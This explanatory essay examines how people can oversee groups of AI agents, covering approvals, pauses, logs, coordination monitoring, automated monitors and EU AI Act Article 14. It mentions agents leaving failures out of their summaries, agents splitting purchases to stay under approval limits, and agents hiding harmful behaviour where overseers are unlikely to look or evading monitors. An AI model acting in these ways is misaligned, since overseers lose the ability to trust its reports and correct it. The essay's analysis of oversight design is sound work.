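| One 30-second pause in which a person can object | 130 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Approval of one selected step | 220 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Approval of three steps | 460 seconds | 370 seconds |

Approvals take the most time, which is one reason to save them for the steps that matter most. Suppose agents make 200 requests a day, four of them harmful, and a tired reviewer who sees them all catches two. If a rule selects 20 requests that include three of the harmful ones, and the reviewer now has time to catch 90% of those, the reviewer catches 2.7 on average. But if the rule selects only two of the harmful requests, the reviewer catches 1.8 on average, and the company would have done better to show the reviewer every request.

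Choosing which steps need approval is easier for payments and deletions than for a conversation in which no single message looks harmful. Mitchell and colleagues recommend fixed limits on what an agent may do without approval, and suggest grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together. They draw on earlier research into how people use automation, and call for tests of how well such designs work with agents.

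Pausing agents when needed takes less of the overseer's time than approving their actions, because the agents carry on unless someone objects. But that means it offers no protection when the overseer is asleep or busy. A pause also has to cover every agent that could continue the harm. In the Flash Crash, a halt in futures trading did not prevent the worst share prices.

Delays can also make people think for themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people made decisions about meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, wait for it or ask for it. These people accepted wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them. The experiment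 also involved only one AI and one decision at a time, which is much simpler than supervising several agents.

Logs hardly slow the agents down. After Überlingen, investigators used flight recorders, stored radio messages and data from one of the collision-avoidance units to reconstruct the collision second by second. Within three months, the BFU had recommended that pilots always follow the unit's instructions. A log can help prevent the next accident, but it can't reverse a collision or a payment to a thief. It also needs to record what agents did, not just what they reported, because an agent may leave its failures out of its summary.

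### Watching how agents coordinate

Approval screens and logs often cover one agent at a time. Jeremiah Bohr argues for "coordination transparency" in a 2026 article of that name in *AI & Society*. He says that when an outcome arises from coordination among machines, a control panel for each machine gives people only an illusion of control. He proposes a log of the agents' interactions, live monitoring of how they coordinate, built-in points where people can intervene, and limits that the agents may not cross.

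Suppose a company lets each of its purchasing agents spend up to €10,000 without approval. Three agents split a €27,000 order and spend €9,000 each. Three overseers who each watch one agent see nothing wrong, but an overseer who can see the agents' messages and their total spending can stop the order.

Software would have to do most of this monitoring, because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 among five agents to 719,400 among 1,200. Companies whose agents deal with each other would also have to share records with each other or with an outside monitor, and might refuse in order to protect trade secrets. Logging takes little time, but stopping agents so a person can intervene takes as long as any other approval.

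Bohr's case for this is theoretical, but aviation gives some idea of how it might work. In 2003, ICAO proposed studying whether the units' instructions could also go automatically to controllers. At Überlingen, such a link could have shown the Zurich controller the instruction to climb about seven seconds before he repeated his own instruction to descend. That might have stopped him, but only if he had noticed and understood it in time. He was also responsible for another aircraft and soon turned his attention back to it.

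### Automated monitors that report to people

An automated monitor can check every message and alert a person to the suspicious ones. Suppose 70 of 70,000 messages are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It produces about 760 alerts, of which 63 are real. At 30 seconds each, a person can read the alerts in a little over six hours, while reading every message would take 583. But only one alert in 12 is real, and a reviewer who keeps seeing false alarms may stop paying attention, as can happen with approvals.

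Getting someone to act on an alert can be harder than detecting the problem. In Karlsruhe the automatic alert worked, but the telephone connection failed. In Zurich, according to computer records, an audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the control room noticed it. OpenAI's staff also let their evaluation continue after an alert in June 2026. A useful monitor therefore needs a person who is free to respond and has instructions for when to stop the agents. It should also indicate when it is out of service, which the visual alert in Zurich failed to do.

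Where a person can't respond in time, the monitor could pause the agents and then call someone. That protects against fast mistakes, but every false alarm stops the work. Agents could also evade a monitor in the same way they could evade a human reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could hide harmful behaviour there. A monitor built on the same model as the agents might also make the same mistakes they do.

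### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

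These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many dealings between agents, such as ordering office chairs or restarting a shop's payment service, will probably fall outside them.

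Article 14 addresses much of what an overseer needs, but it fits a single system better than several agents from different companies. Suppose an employer's recruitment agent asks a second company's agent to check qualifications and a third company's agent to rank the applicants. Each company could give its overseer a clear display and a working stop button. But if the second agent misreads foreign degrees, the third will rank applicants with those degrees too low, and it may be that no overseer can see why. Regulators could treat the three agents as one system and require oversight of the whole, but Article 14 does not specify how to oversee such a chain. Wilson and colleagues say the legal meaning of effective human oversight is still unclear even in general.

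They also point out that some rights to an explanation in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", which can give a company a reason to add a person who changes nothing. Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, but Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether people can do what the rules require at every decision. Regulators could find out by having companies plant errors in the exchanges between agents and report how many their overseers catch at normal working speed.
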